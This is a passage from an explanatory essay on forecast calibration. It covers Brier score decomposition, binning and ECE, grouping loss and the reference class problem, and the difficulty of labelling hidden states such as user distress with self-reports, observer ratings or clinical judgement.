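| Rating | Tasks | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Standard | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Effort | Standard | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Confidence | Hard | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Ability | Hard | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Effort | Hard | 0.042 | 0.046 |

On the hard tasks, confidence ratings did far worse than a constant forecast of each model's own success rate, because their reliability term was ten times their resolution term. They were too high for every model, by between 20 percentage points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 63 (a small version of Qwen 3). Effort ratings did better on both terms, but their advantage over the constant forecast was only 0.004 (resolution of 0.046 minus reliability of 0.042), so they would be of little use as probabilities without recalibration.

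The resolution results are more robust than the reliability results. No model stated a probability, and a confidence of 7 out of 10 doesn't have to mean 67%. A different conversion would change the reliability terms, but any conversion that keeps the ratings in the same order leaves the groups, and therefore the resolution, unchanged. The conversion can also give odd results. Gemini 3.0 Flash's ratings of its self-esteem have a reliability term of 0.709 on the standard tasks, probably because the model nearly always gave the same rating and the conversion turned it into a probability close to 0%.

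The ratings had some practical value. Claude answered 28.2% of the hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 35.2% of the questions it chose to answer right if the prompt first asked for a confidence rating, and 39.4% if the prompt asked for an effort rating. GPT 5.2 mini's accuracy was almost the same with either rating (45.6% and 45.7%).

A model can also get good resolution just by recognising the type of question. Claude got 4% of one set of advanced mathematics questions right and 62% of a set of multiple-choice questions in five African and Indian languages. A rating that was low for all the mathematics and high for all the multiple choice would have good resolution, even if it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They report that when they controlled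 for an outside estimate of difficulty, the ability, effort and confidence ratings largely kept their predictive value.

Pooling different claims causes a further problem, because the base rate of "yes" then depends on how each question is worded. Merkle and Hartman encountered this in a geopolitical forecasting tournament with questions ranging from elections to epidemics. Suppose a company pools 100 forecasts of "the user is frustrated", of which 33 are true, with 100 forecasts of "the user understood the answer", of which 67 are true. The base rate is 50% and the uncertainty term is 0.25. If the company rewords the second claim as "the user did not understand" and reverses the forecasts to match, the base rate becomes 33% and the uncertainty term 0.2211. The Brier score stays the same, so resolution minus reliability must fall by 0.0289, although no forecast has got worse. Merkle and Hartman's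 remedy is to average over the possible ways of choosing which answer to each question counts as "yes". A company with enough data can instead analyse each claim separately.

### What bins do to the terms

The frustration model's score was easy to split into these parts because the model used only three percentages. Most systems produce forecasts such as 0.713 that may never occur twice. If every case is its own group, each recalibrated forecast equals the outcome and gets a perfect score of 0. The reliability term then equals the original forecasts' Brier score, and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term, however good or bad the forecasts are. To avoid this, analysts sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of positive cases.

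After binning, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that two more terms are needed. One is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, which raises the score. The other is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within each bin, which lowers the score if higher forecasts in a bin tend to go with positive cases.

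Suppose an analyst puts the frustration model's 50% and 80% forecasts into one bin. The bin's average forecast is 68%, and 28 of its 50 users (56%) said yes.

| | Three groups | Two bins |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |
| Resolution | 0.0541 | 0.0529 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2211 | 0.2211 |
| Sum of the three terms | 0.1840 | 0.1804 |
| Variance within bins | 0 | 0.0108 |
| Twice the covariance within bins | 0 | 0.0072 |
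| Brier score | 0.1840 | 0.1840 |

Binning makes the model look better calibrated because the accurate 50% forecasts dilute the inflated 80% ones. Stephenson and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score of 0.19.

Researchers disagree about where the leftover 0.0036 belongs. Stephenson and colleagues include it in resolution, since relabelling the forecasts one by one cannot easily remove it. Siegert, who uses score differences, counts it as part of reliability. For the same forecasts and the same two bins, the reliability term is therefore 0.0122 under Stephenson's convention and 0.0158 under Siegert's, so a published figure means little unless researchers report which convention they used.

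Isotonic regression avoids the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed this approach, called CORP, in 2021, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* summarises it. The method sorts the forecasts and fits recalibrated values that never fall as the forecasts rise, pooling neighbouring groups wherever the observed shares do fall. It then computes the terms as differences between scores, so they add up exactly.

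The frustration model's shares already rise, from 10% to 50% to 60%, so the method doesn't change them and reproduces Murphy's numbers. If 13 of the 20 users in the 50% group had said yes (65%), the share would fall to 60% in the next group. The method would then pool the two groups and give both a recalibrated value of 31/50, or 62%.

Isotonic regression assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event, which seems reasonable. Murphy's formula makes no such assumption. Suppose a model gives 50 users a 40% chance of being frustrated, and 30 of them are, then gives another 50 users a 60% chance, and only 20 are. Murphy's formula gives a resolution of 0.01 because the two groups' rates of frustration differ. Isotonic regression pools the groups, so the resolution is zero. Zero is the better figure for a company about to act on the forecasts as they stand, though someone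 who noticed the reversal could still use the model.

### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a reliability term above zero, because the observed shares vary by chance. In a group of *n*ₖ cases with a true rate of *r*ₖ, the observed share has a variance of *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/*n*ₖ. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected reliability term is the average of these variances, weighted by group size. With the frustration model's three groups, that average is (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/100 = 0.0057, a third of the 0.017 observed. Chance is a poor explanation for the rest, because if the 80% forecasts were right, 18 or fewer yes answers out of 30 would occur only about one time in a hundred.

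Ferro and Fricker's *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (2012) shows that the standard formulas overestimate the reliability term, underestimate uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. It also proves that no unbiased version exists and proposes a version with smaller biases. Subtracting an estimate of the chance variation from the frustration model's reliability term leaves about 0.011. However, Siegert found in the 2013 paper that corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample.

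Because of this bias, the standard split also gives too optimistic an estimate of the score a forecaster could reach by recalibrating, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns. The 0.167 in the example is what the corrected percentages would have scored on the same 100 conversations used to correct them. They would probably do somewhat worse on the next 100.

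Rare states require very large samples. Estimating the true rate behind a 70% forecast to within about 5 percentage points takes about 320 labelled cases. At a base rate of 0.15%, a calibrated system would have to make forecasts for at least 150,000 users to produce 320 forecasts of 70%, and all 320 of those users would have to answer the question.

### Expected calibration error and how to game it

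Papers on language models often report the *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead of the reliability term. The ECE averages the absolute gap between forecast and observed share rather than the squared gap. For the frustration model, the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 percentage points, which is easier to explain than a reliability term of 0.017.

ECE depends heavily on how the forecasts are binned. For the model that has things backwards, ECE is 20 percentage points if the 40% and 60% forecasts are in separate bins. If they share a bin, the average forecast and the observed share are both 50%, so ECE is zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used up to ten bins with roughly equal numbers of cases and left out any bin with fewer than ten cases. Both choices are sensible, but other sensible choices could give a different ECE.

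A forecaster can also lower its ECE by making its forecasts less informative. Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that reports each probability exactly never repeats a number, so every case is its own group and the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least 1/3. A forecaster that says 50% for every case has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. They also prove that, for the calibration measures known until then, including those without bins, replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the measured error. A company that had to report its ECE to a regulator could therefore improve the number by giving every case the same forecast, even though such forecasts can't distinguish one case from another.

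Their own measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, removes this incentive. It works as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each part, add up forecast minus outcome over all the cases, and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

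For the frustration model, the sums of forecast minus outcome are 5, 0 and 6 in the three groups. A cut-off between 20% and 80% separates the first group from the third and gives 25 + 36 = 61. Any other cut-off leaves them together and gives 11² = 121. The average over all cut-offs is 0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 121 = 85, and dividing by 100² gives 0.0085.

The measure is *truthful*, meaning that no forecaster can expect to lower it by departing from the true probabilities. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, an honest forecaster's expected error is the same however its cases fall into the two parts, so no forecaster gains by altering forecasts to move cases from one part to the other. ECE and the binned reliability term lack this property. The binned reliability term divides by the size of each bin, so a forecaster can gain by merging bins.

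A truthful measure does not reward vagueness, but it may still give no credit for information. If the true rates in the three groups are 10%, 50% and 60%, a forecaster that reports those rates has an expected error of 0.0017. A forecaster that reports 33% for everyone has the same expected error, because its errors in the three groups cancel out. A company would still need the resolution term, or the Brier score itself, to see that only the first forecaster can tell users apart.

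The guarantee also holds only if the outcomes are independent. If the 100 conversations come from 30 people, some of whom are frustrated all week, the outcomes are correlated and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover forecasts made one after another, with each outcome revealed before the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) states that a truthful measure in that setting must give honest forecasts the lowest expected error, however the outcomes depend on one another. In 2025 Hartline and colleagues left open whether any sound measure achieves this.

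A calibration measure can fail to be truthful even when it is built from truthful ones. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-calibration, which takes a forecaster's worst result over all proper scores. Honest forecasting is the best strategy under each of those scores, but not under U-calibration. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) finds a similar problem when there are several possible answers. Many systems name the most likely emotion, such as anger rather than sadness or fear, and state their confidence in that one label. A measure that is truthful for yes-or-no questions is not truthful when applied to that confidence.

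## What calibration over many people says about one person

Suppose a well-calibrated system tells a user that there is a 70% chance they are distressed. The user will probably take this as a statement about themselves, on reasoning like this:

1. Of the users to whom the system assigns 70%, 70% are distressed.
2. The system assigned 70% to this user.
3. Everyone to whom the system assigns 70% has the same chance of being distressed.
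4. So this user's chance of being distressed is 70%.

Calibration guarantees line 1, and line 2 can be confirmed from the system's log. Line 3, which usually goes unstated, is the premise that fails, because calibration fixes only the group's average chance. A group that averages 70% could consist entirely of people with a 70% chance, or half could have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance.

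Without line 3, a weaker conclusion still follows. If someone picks a user at random from the group and knows nothing else about them, 70% is the right probability. But the user knows much more than that, and often the company does too.

### Grouping loss

Suppose a system assigns each of 200 users a 50% probability of being distressed. Of the 100 who mention that they have stopped sleeping, 90 are distressed, compared with 10 of the other 100. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 100 of the 200 users are distressed. But they are 40 percentage points too low for the users who mention not sleeping and 40 points too high for the rest.

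This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a call from a counsellor does the same 60 units of good or 40 units of harm as the police visit, and so has the same 40% threshold. The company would call all 200 users, for a net gain of 2,000 units, but calling only the sleepless users would gain 5,000.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use the name *grouping loss* for what a forecaster loses by giving the same number to people with different chances. They take the idea from a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach. Let *q* be the share of positive cases among people who look alike on everything the system could have used, and let *o* be the average of *q* among people with the same forecast. Then

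*o*(1 − *o*) = variance of *q* + average of *q*(1 − *q*).

The left side is the Brier score these people would get if the system reported *o* for all of them. The variance of *q* is the grouping loss. The last term is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even if each person's forecast were their own *q*. For the 200 users, this gives 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. Averaging over all forecasts and adding any miscalibration gives the whole score:

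*B* = reliability term + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

In Murphy's split, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss together equal uncertainty minus resolution. Their sum was 0.167 for the frustration model, but the table of forecasts and answers cannot show how much of that is grouping loss. Recalibration does not reduce grouping loss or improve resolution.

How much of the loss is irreducible also depends on what information counts as available to the system. If that included the user's own knowledge of how they feel, almost none of the loss would be irreducible.

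Nobody can observe *q*, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They group cases with similar forecasts, use half of the data to divide each group into regions with different outcome rates, and measure those rates on the other half. The variance in outcome rates between regions is part of the grouping loss. The method doesn't measure variation within a region, so it can detect grouping loss but can't rule it out.

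For example, suppose a system gives each of 30 users an 80% chance of being frustrated, and 18 of them say they are. If 12 of the 15 users who repeated a question say they are frustrated, and 6 of the other 15 do, the rates are 80% and 40%, and the variance between them is 0.04. Chance alone would produce some difference between two groups of 15, so the method's correction lowers the estimate to 0.034.

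Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renderings of familiar objects. The researchers found substantial grouping loss in most of the classifiers, even after recalibration, but little or none on the standard test images. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss only on topics it had not trained on. A distress model may therefore be most at risk of grouping loss when its users differ from the people in its training data.

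The obvious fix is to replace each forecast with the observed rate in its region. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that, if the rates are known exactly, this keeps the forecasts calibrated and never increases the grouping loss. In practice, smaller regions make the rates harder to estimate. In a small example in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), using smaller regions cut the grouping loss from 0.15 to 0.12 but raised the calibration loss from 0 to 0.29.

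### The reference class problem

Dividing the 200 users by sleep gave rates of 90% and 10%, but dividing them another way would give different rates. One of the sleepless users may be a nurse on night shifts, and perhaps only 30% of sleepless night-shift nurses are distressed. Deciding which group's frequency to use as one person's probability is called the *reference class problem*.

Using the narrowest group does not solve the reference class problem, because a group of people exactly like this user contains only this user. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% on the scouts and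 33% on the Canadians.

The totals show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in all, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must have been counted twice. If twelve people had paid, the totals wouldn't settle whether he was one of them.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to the fairness of risk scores. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration in one of them does not determine what a person's score means. Only a perfect forecaster is calibrated in every group, because the people any other forecaster got wrong can be made into a group.

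It seems harsh to blame a forecaster for that last group, since nobody could identify it before learning the outcomes. Hu's objection is much stronger for groups that someone could have identified in advance, such as the sleepless users.

A test can avoid the problem by fixing the reference class in the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the correct probability from US life tables, so they don't have to wait for anyone to die. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the results.

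Across eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, the average stated probability of being within one year was 34.2%, while the tables gave 9.6%. For being within 20 years, the average was too low, at 80.5% against 92.0%. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 percentage points, and the other six averaged 15.0.

Comparing forecasts with a rate instead of with individual deaths removes a lot of chance variation. But Michael and colleagues can call the table's figures true probabilities only because the questions mention nothing except age and sex. If a question added that the man smoked, the table would still give the same figure, and a model that sensibly allowed for smoking would score worse for doing so.

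A company that scored distress forecasts against survey rates would penalize a system for using what each person tells it. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of young women are distressed, and a young woman writes that she has cried every day for a week. A system that put the probability that she is distressed at 70% would have a squared error of 0.25 against the survey rate, while one that ignored her message and said 20% would have an error of zero.

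### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion in a group, and the best defence of this reading does not claim that the proportion is also a hidden property of each member. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably the rate among women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that she was right to treat this as her own risk, provided she understood it as the output of a method her doctors had chosen. Another method could have given a different number, and neither would be the "true" one.

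Höltgen considers a method good if its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur in the sets of cases its user cares about. Höltgen therefore denies that the reference class problem is a real problem, since people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on those sets.

Calibration over many people is useful to a company that makes the same decision about thousands of users. If the company calls 1,000 users who each have a calibrated 70% forecast of distress, it can expect about 300 of them not to be distressed, and it doesn't need to know which ones. Calibration is less useful to a user with one decision to make. Höltgen accepts that someone who faces only a few serious choices, such as a cancer treatment, cannot assume calibration over so few cases, though a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next forecast.

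On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability expresses how strongly someone with given information should expect something to be true, so it can apply directly to one person. This fits hidden states well, because the user is already either distressed or not, and only the forecaster's information is incomplete. However, Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this reading has its own version of the reference class problem. A forecaster still has to decide how much the rates of distress among nurses, young women and people who have stopped sleeping should affect its belief about someone who belongs to all three groups.

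Dawid (2014) argues in *On Individual Risk* that the user has reason to care what a forecaster believes, because those beliefs can earn trust through their record. His argument rests on a theorem from his 1982 paper "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian". According to the theorem, a forecaster that follows the rules of probability and learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. If it then proves miscalibrated, something it was certain of has failed to happen, which discredits its other probabilities too.

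If it rained every second day, someone who always says 50% would pass the ordinary calibration test. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of days that one could select in advance from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Two forecasters who have the same information and pass every such test must eventually agree.

The theorem holds only in the limit. Either forecaster could change its forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the theorem does not fix the probability for any one person. The forecasts also depend on the information each forecaster has. If one forecaster says 40% for a set of people, a better-informed one may give some of them 10% and others 80%, as long as its forecasts average 40% over the set. Dawid does not believe that objective individual risks exist.

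### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

A good calibration record is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the forecaster fail.

A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can't do this. *U-Calibration* (2023) points out that the opponent can make the event fail whenever the forecast is 50% or more and happen whenever it is lower. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, and repeated forecasts of the same number always miss in the same direction.

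Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing at random. For example, it can find two neighbouring percentages, such as 40% and 41%, where the event has so far happened too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one, and pick between them at random. If the event happens, the record gets worse at 40% but better at 41%, and if it doesn't, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the expected effects nearly cancel whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the whole method but not the random choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) state in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error of such methods shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts make it about ten times smaller.

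A program that never read a message could therefore produce calibrated forecasts of users' distress, provided someone told it after each forecast whether the user was distressed. If it received answers to a pop-up instead, it would become calibrated to those answers.

### Calibration in many groups at once

The main fix is to require calibration within many groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Among the members of each chosen group who receive a given forecast, the average true probability must be within a chosen tolerance α of that forecast, with some allowance for very small sets. The groups may overlap, but a computation of limited complexity must be able to pick out each one from the available data, which excludes Hu's group of people the forecaster got wrong.

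Their algorithm finds a group in which some forecast is off by more than the tolerance, shifts that forecast for the group's members, and repeats. If a shift corrects a gap of *d* for a share *w* of all users, it lowers the expected Brier score by *w* × *d*². For the 200 users, raising the forecast for the sleepless half from 50% to 90% lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, and lowering the forecast for the other half to 10% does the same. Together these shifts remove the grouping loss of 0.16. Because every correction improves the score, the process must end, and multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy.

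It can require a lot of data, though. The number of labelled cases that guarantees success grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and allowing groups of 1% of users instead of 10% multiplies it by about 32. These are worst-case figures, and a company might need far fewer cases in practice.

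For rare states, a useful tolerance would have to be much smaller than one percentage point. If 0.15% of users are in danger, a system that gives everyone a 0% chance of being in danger is within one percentage point overall and in every group where fewer than 1% are in danger.

Multicalibration also does not single out one correct model, because two models can be calibrated on all the same groups and still disagree about many individuals. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use the disagreement to improve the models. Suppose model A gives each of 1,000 users a 70% chance of being distressed and model B gives each a 40% chance. If 450 of them turn out to be distressed, model A is 25 points too high, and lowering its forecasts to 45% reduces its average squared error on those users by 0.0625. Repeating this produces two models that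 agree about almost everyone.

Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem becomes less serious when a model makes predictions about many people, but remains for a single person. In the earlier paper's example, this person is Kasey, and the models agree about 99% of people but not about him. Because there are few people like Kasey, an institution can have experts examine their cases or use whichever forecast favours them. When the forecasts are about distress, it isn't obvious which one favours the person, since a high one might bring welcome help or an unwanted call.

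Agreement between models does not show that they are right. Roth and colleagues point out that no one could tell from a record of rain whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God chose the wet days at random before time began. Distress is like rain in the second case, because each user is already distressed or calm when the system makes its forecast. If a distressed user who hides it well and a calm user have identical data, including their messages, any model that relies on those data must give them the same probability.

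## Self-reports, observers and clinicians as substitutes for the hidden state

To score a forecast that a user is distressed, a company needs a label. It can ask the user, someone who has read the conversation, or a clinician. Their answers often differ, partly because people make mistakes and partly because the label depends on exactly what the company asks.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

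Suppose a chatbot gives a user a third wrong answer and the user types "Great, thanks a lot." The *felt emotion* is what the user experiences, perhaps annoyance. The *expressed emotion* is what the user conveys in the message, which might be sarcasm or mere politeness. The *perceived emotion* is what a reader infers from the message, and a hurried annotator could easily choose gratitude. If the user was annoyed and the annotator chose gratitude, a system that gave annoyance a 70% probability would get a much larger penalty when scored against the annotator's label than against the felt emotion.

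Perceived emotion is the right target for some purposes, such as predicting whether other people will find a message hostile. But distress is a felt state, so a reader's label is only a proxy for it. The user's own answer is also a proxy, since people can misjudge or hide what they feel, but researchers sometimes treat it as the state itself. For example, *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), a study with 20 users, describes their self-reports as the objective "ground truth" of their internal states.

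### Authors and readers

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' emotion labels for their own posts with readers' labels. They recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their posts from the previous year. For each post, the writer marked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

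In the table, the authors' labels count as correct. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. All the figures are averages over the emotions (*macro* averages), so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
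|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People dissimilar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than the people because they found more of the authors' emotions, not because their labels were more often right. Li and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions for both people and models.

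Majority voting probably made the human annotators look worse, because it discards any emotion that only one of the three noticed. When the researchers combined the labels of the three dissimilar annotators by majority vote, the result shared no emotion with the author's labels for at least half of the posts.

Readers did well when the author used a word or phrase such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the post contained few clues. One author introduced a pet dove by name, added a smiley, and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the readers could not see. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. The researchers suspected that some labels were careless but kept them because no outsider can check them, so the low scores partly reflect authors' mistakes.

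Each post's author marked what it expressed, not what they had felt when writing it. The study therefore shows that readers often miss even feelings that the author believes the text expresses. It doesn't measure how often readers miss feelings the author kept out of the text. The models are also old. The newest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

More recent models still disagree with people about what those people felt. For *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 people in the United States and Britain described a recent event that had affected them emotionally and labelled the emotions involved. Five observers read each of 500 of these stories. On negative emotions, the observers scored a macro F1 of 0.45 against the writers' labels, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5.2 and 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On positive emotions, the scores were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.50. When F1 was averaged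 over stories instead of emotions, the observers scored 0.62 on positive emotions, higher than the models' 0.56 and 0.49. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones, because the texts and lists of emotions were different.

A further test suggests that the stories left out information the models needed. Sun and colleagues had also asked the writers how they judged the event, for example how much control they had and who was responsible. All six models predicted the writers' ratings of the event better when the models had these answers. When a model had to infer the answers from the story, most of its predictions got worse.

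### Observers who agree with each other

Companies often check their labels by seeing whether several annotators agree, but annotators can mostly agree and still be wrong about what the person felt.

For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people played customers in twelve chats each with what the researchers told them was a chatbot, though a student was typing the replies. After about an hour and a half, the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation. Three observers labelled the same messages. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.61 among the observers but averaged 0.21 between an observer and the participants.

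The observers agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, with an alpha of 0.96, probably because customers write "thank you". But in 56% of the cases where an observer or the participant marked gratitude, only the observer did. For relief and fear, only the participant marked the emotion in over 70% of cases. A system that gave a high probability of gratitude whenever a customer wrote "thank you" would score very well against the observers' labels but much worse against the customers' own.

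The gap between 0.61 and 0.21 probably overstates how badly the observers read feelings. The observers had practice with the list of emotions, while the participants had no training and were labelling messages from eleven conversations earlier. The participants were also acting out complaints, such as one about a cancelled flight, so some may have labelled the emotion of the customer they were playing. However, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) cites earlier studies of speech that also found more agreement among observers than between observers and speakers.

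### Asking at the time and asking later

El-Tawil and her colleagues tested whether models trained on observers' labels can predict speakers' self-reports. They trained models on part of a 237-hour collection of podcast recordings in which observers had rated *valence* (how negative or positive the speaker sounded) and *activation* (how calm or excited). They then compared the models' ratings with speakers' self-reports in two other collections.

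In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes and rated themselves straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors rated short segments of their performances after watching the recordings. The study measured agreement by the *concordance correlation coefficient*. For two sets of ratings, *x* and *y*, it is

2 × cov(*x*, *y*) / [var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²].

It is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set of ratings is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

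| Concordance with speakers' self-reports | MuSE, rated at the time | IEMOCAP, rated later |
|---|---|---|
| Observers, activation | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Observers, valence | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Audio model, activation | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Audio model, valence | 0.26 | 0.42 |

In MuSE, the audio model's activation ratings had a concordance of 0.48 with the observers' ratings but close to zero with the speakers' own. The model predicted fairly well how excited the speakers sounded to other people, but not how excited they said they were. Models that used transcripts did slightly better on valence, with a concordance of about 0.3.

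El-Tawil and colleagues think the later ratings agree better with observers because the actors had watched themselves. Someone watching a recording of their own face and voice has much the same evidence as an observer and may partly judge as an observer would. If so, the higher agreement doesn't mean that the later ratings are a better record of what the person felt. Other differences between the two collections could also explain the higher agreement. IEMOCAP's emotions were acted, and its ratings apply to segments of about four seconds, while a MuSE speaker gave one rating for the whole monologue. To separate these explanations, the same speakers would have to rate the same recordings both at the time and later.

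The models did much better on passages that seemed personally significant to the speaker. The language model gpt-oss-20B rated each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5. For passages rated 5, its valence predictions had a concordance with self-reports of 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. For passages rated 1 or 2, concordance was close to zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

This may mean that people show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them. But the same model rated the significance and predicted the valence, so it may have given high significance to passages whose emotion it could easily read. However, some of the podcast-trained models, which were not used to rate significance, also did well at level 5. The significant passages may also have been more extreme, both positive and negative, which would tend to raise concordance by spreading the ratings more widely.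 The researchers report almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that would also be true if very happy and very unhappy passages both got high significance ratings.

### Whether people know their own states

Self-reports make sense as labels only if people have some idea of what they feel. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour mostly by relying on general ideas about plausible causes.

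This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. The passers-by knew which stockings they preferred and were wrong only about why. A user may likewise know that they are frustrated without knowing why. "Are you frustrated?" is therefore a safer question than "Are you frustrated with the last answer?", because the second also requires the user to identify a cause, and a user who is frustrated because they slept badly may sincerely blame the chatbot.

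The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people also make gross errors about their current conscious experience. In one example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He examines his feelings carefully and finds no anger, but he accepts that she is right, because she reads his face better than he can introspect. If he is right about such cases, an observer's label can be more accurate than the person's own.

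Defenders of self-report don't need to claim that it is infallible. In their 1984 book *Protocol Analysis*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other evidence. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. The best argument for self-report is that people have evidence about themselves that nobody else has. They know what happened before the conversation, what they decided not to type and, at least roughly, how they feel. The owner of the dove knew that the post was about love. A person is therefore usually the best single witness to how they feel, though a spouse may sometimes do better.

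*Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (Kothe, Mullen and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why psychiatric patients may give misleading self-reports. They may fear stigma, or fear losing their freedom if they admit that they might harm someone. Some conditions, such as psychosis, also limit people's insight into their own symptoms. Self-report is therefore a better label for frustration, where the user has little reason to lie, than for suicidal intent. If users know that a company might call their parents or the police after a "yes", they will answer less truthfully and the labels will be less accurate.

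### Clinicians

A clinician's judgement often depends on the patient's own account, so it doesn't always avoid these problems. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal because she had not said so. Kothe and colleagues cite research in which interview-based methods detected at most 41% of people with suicidal thoughts and around half of those with major depression. Clinicians can notice symptoms that patients don't recognise, but they can't reliably discover what a patient is determined to hide.

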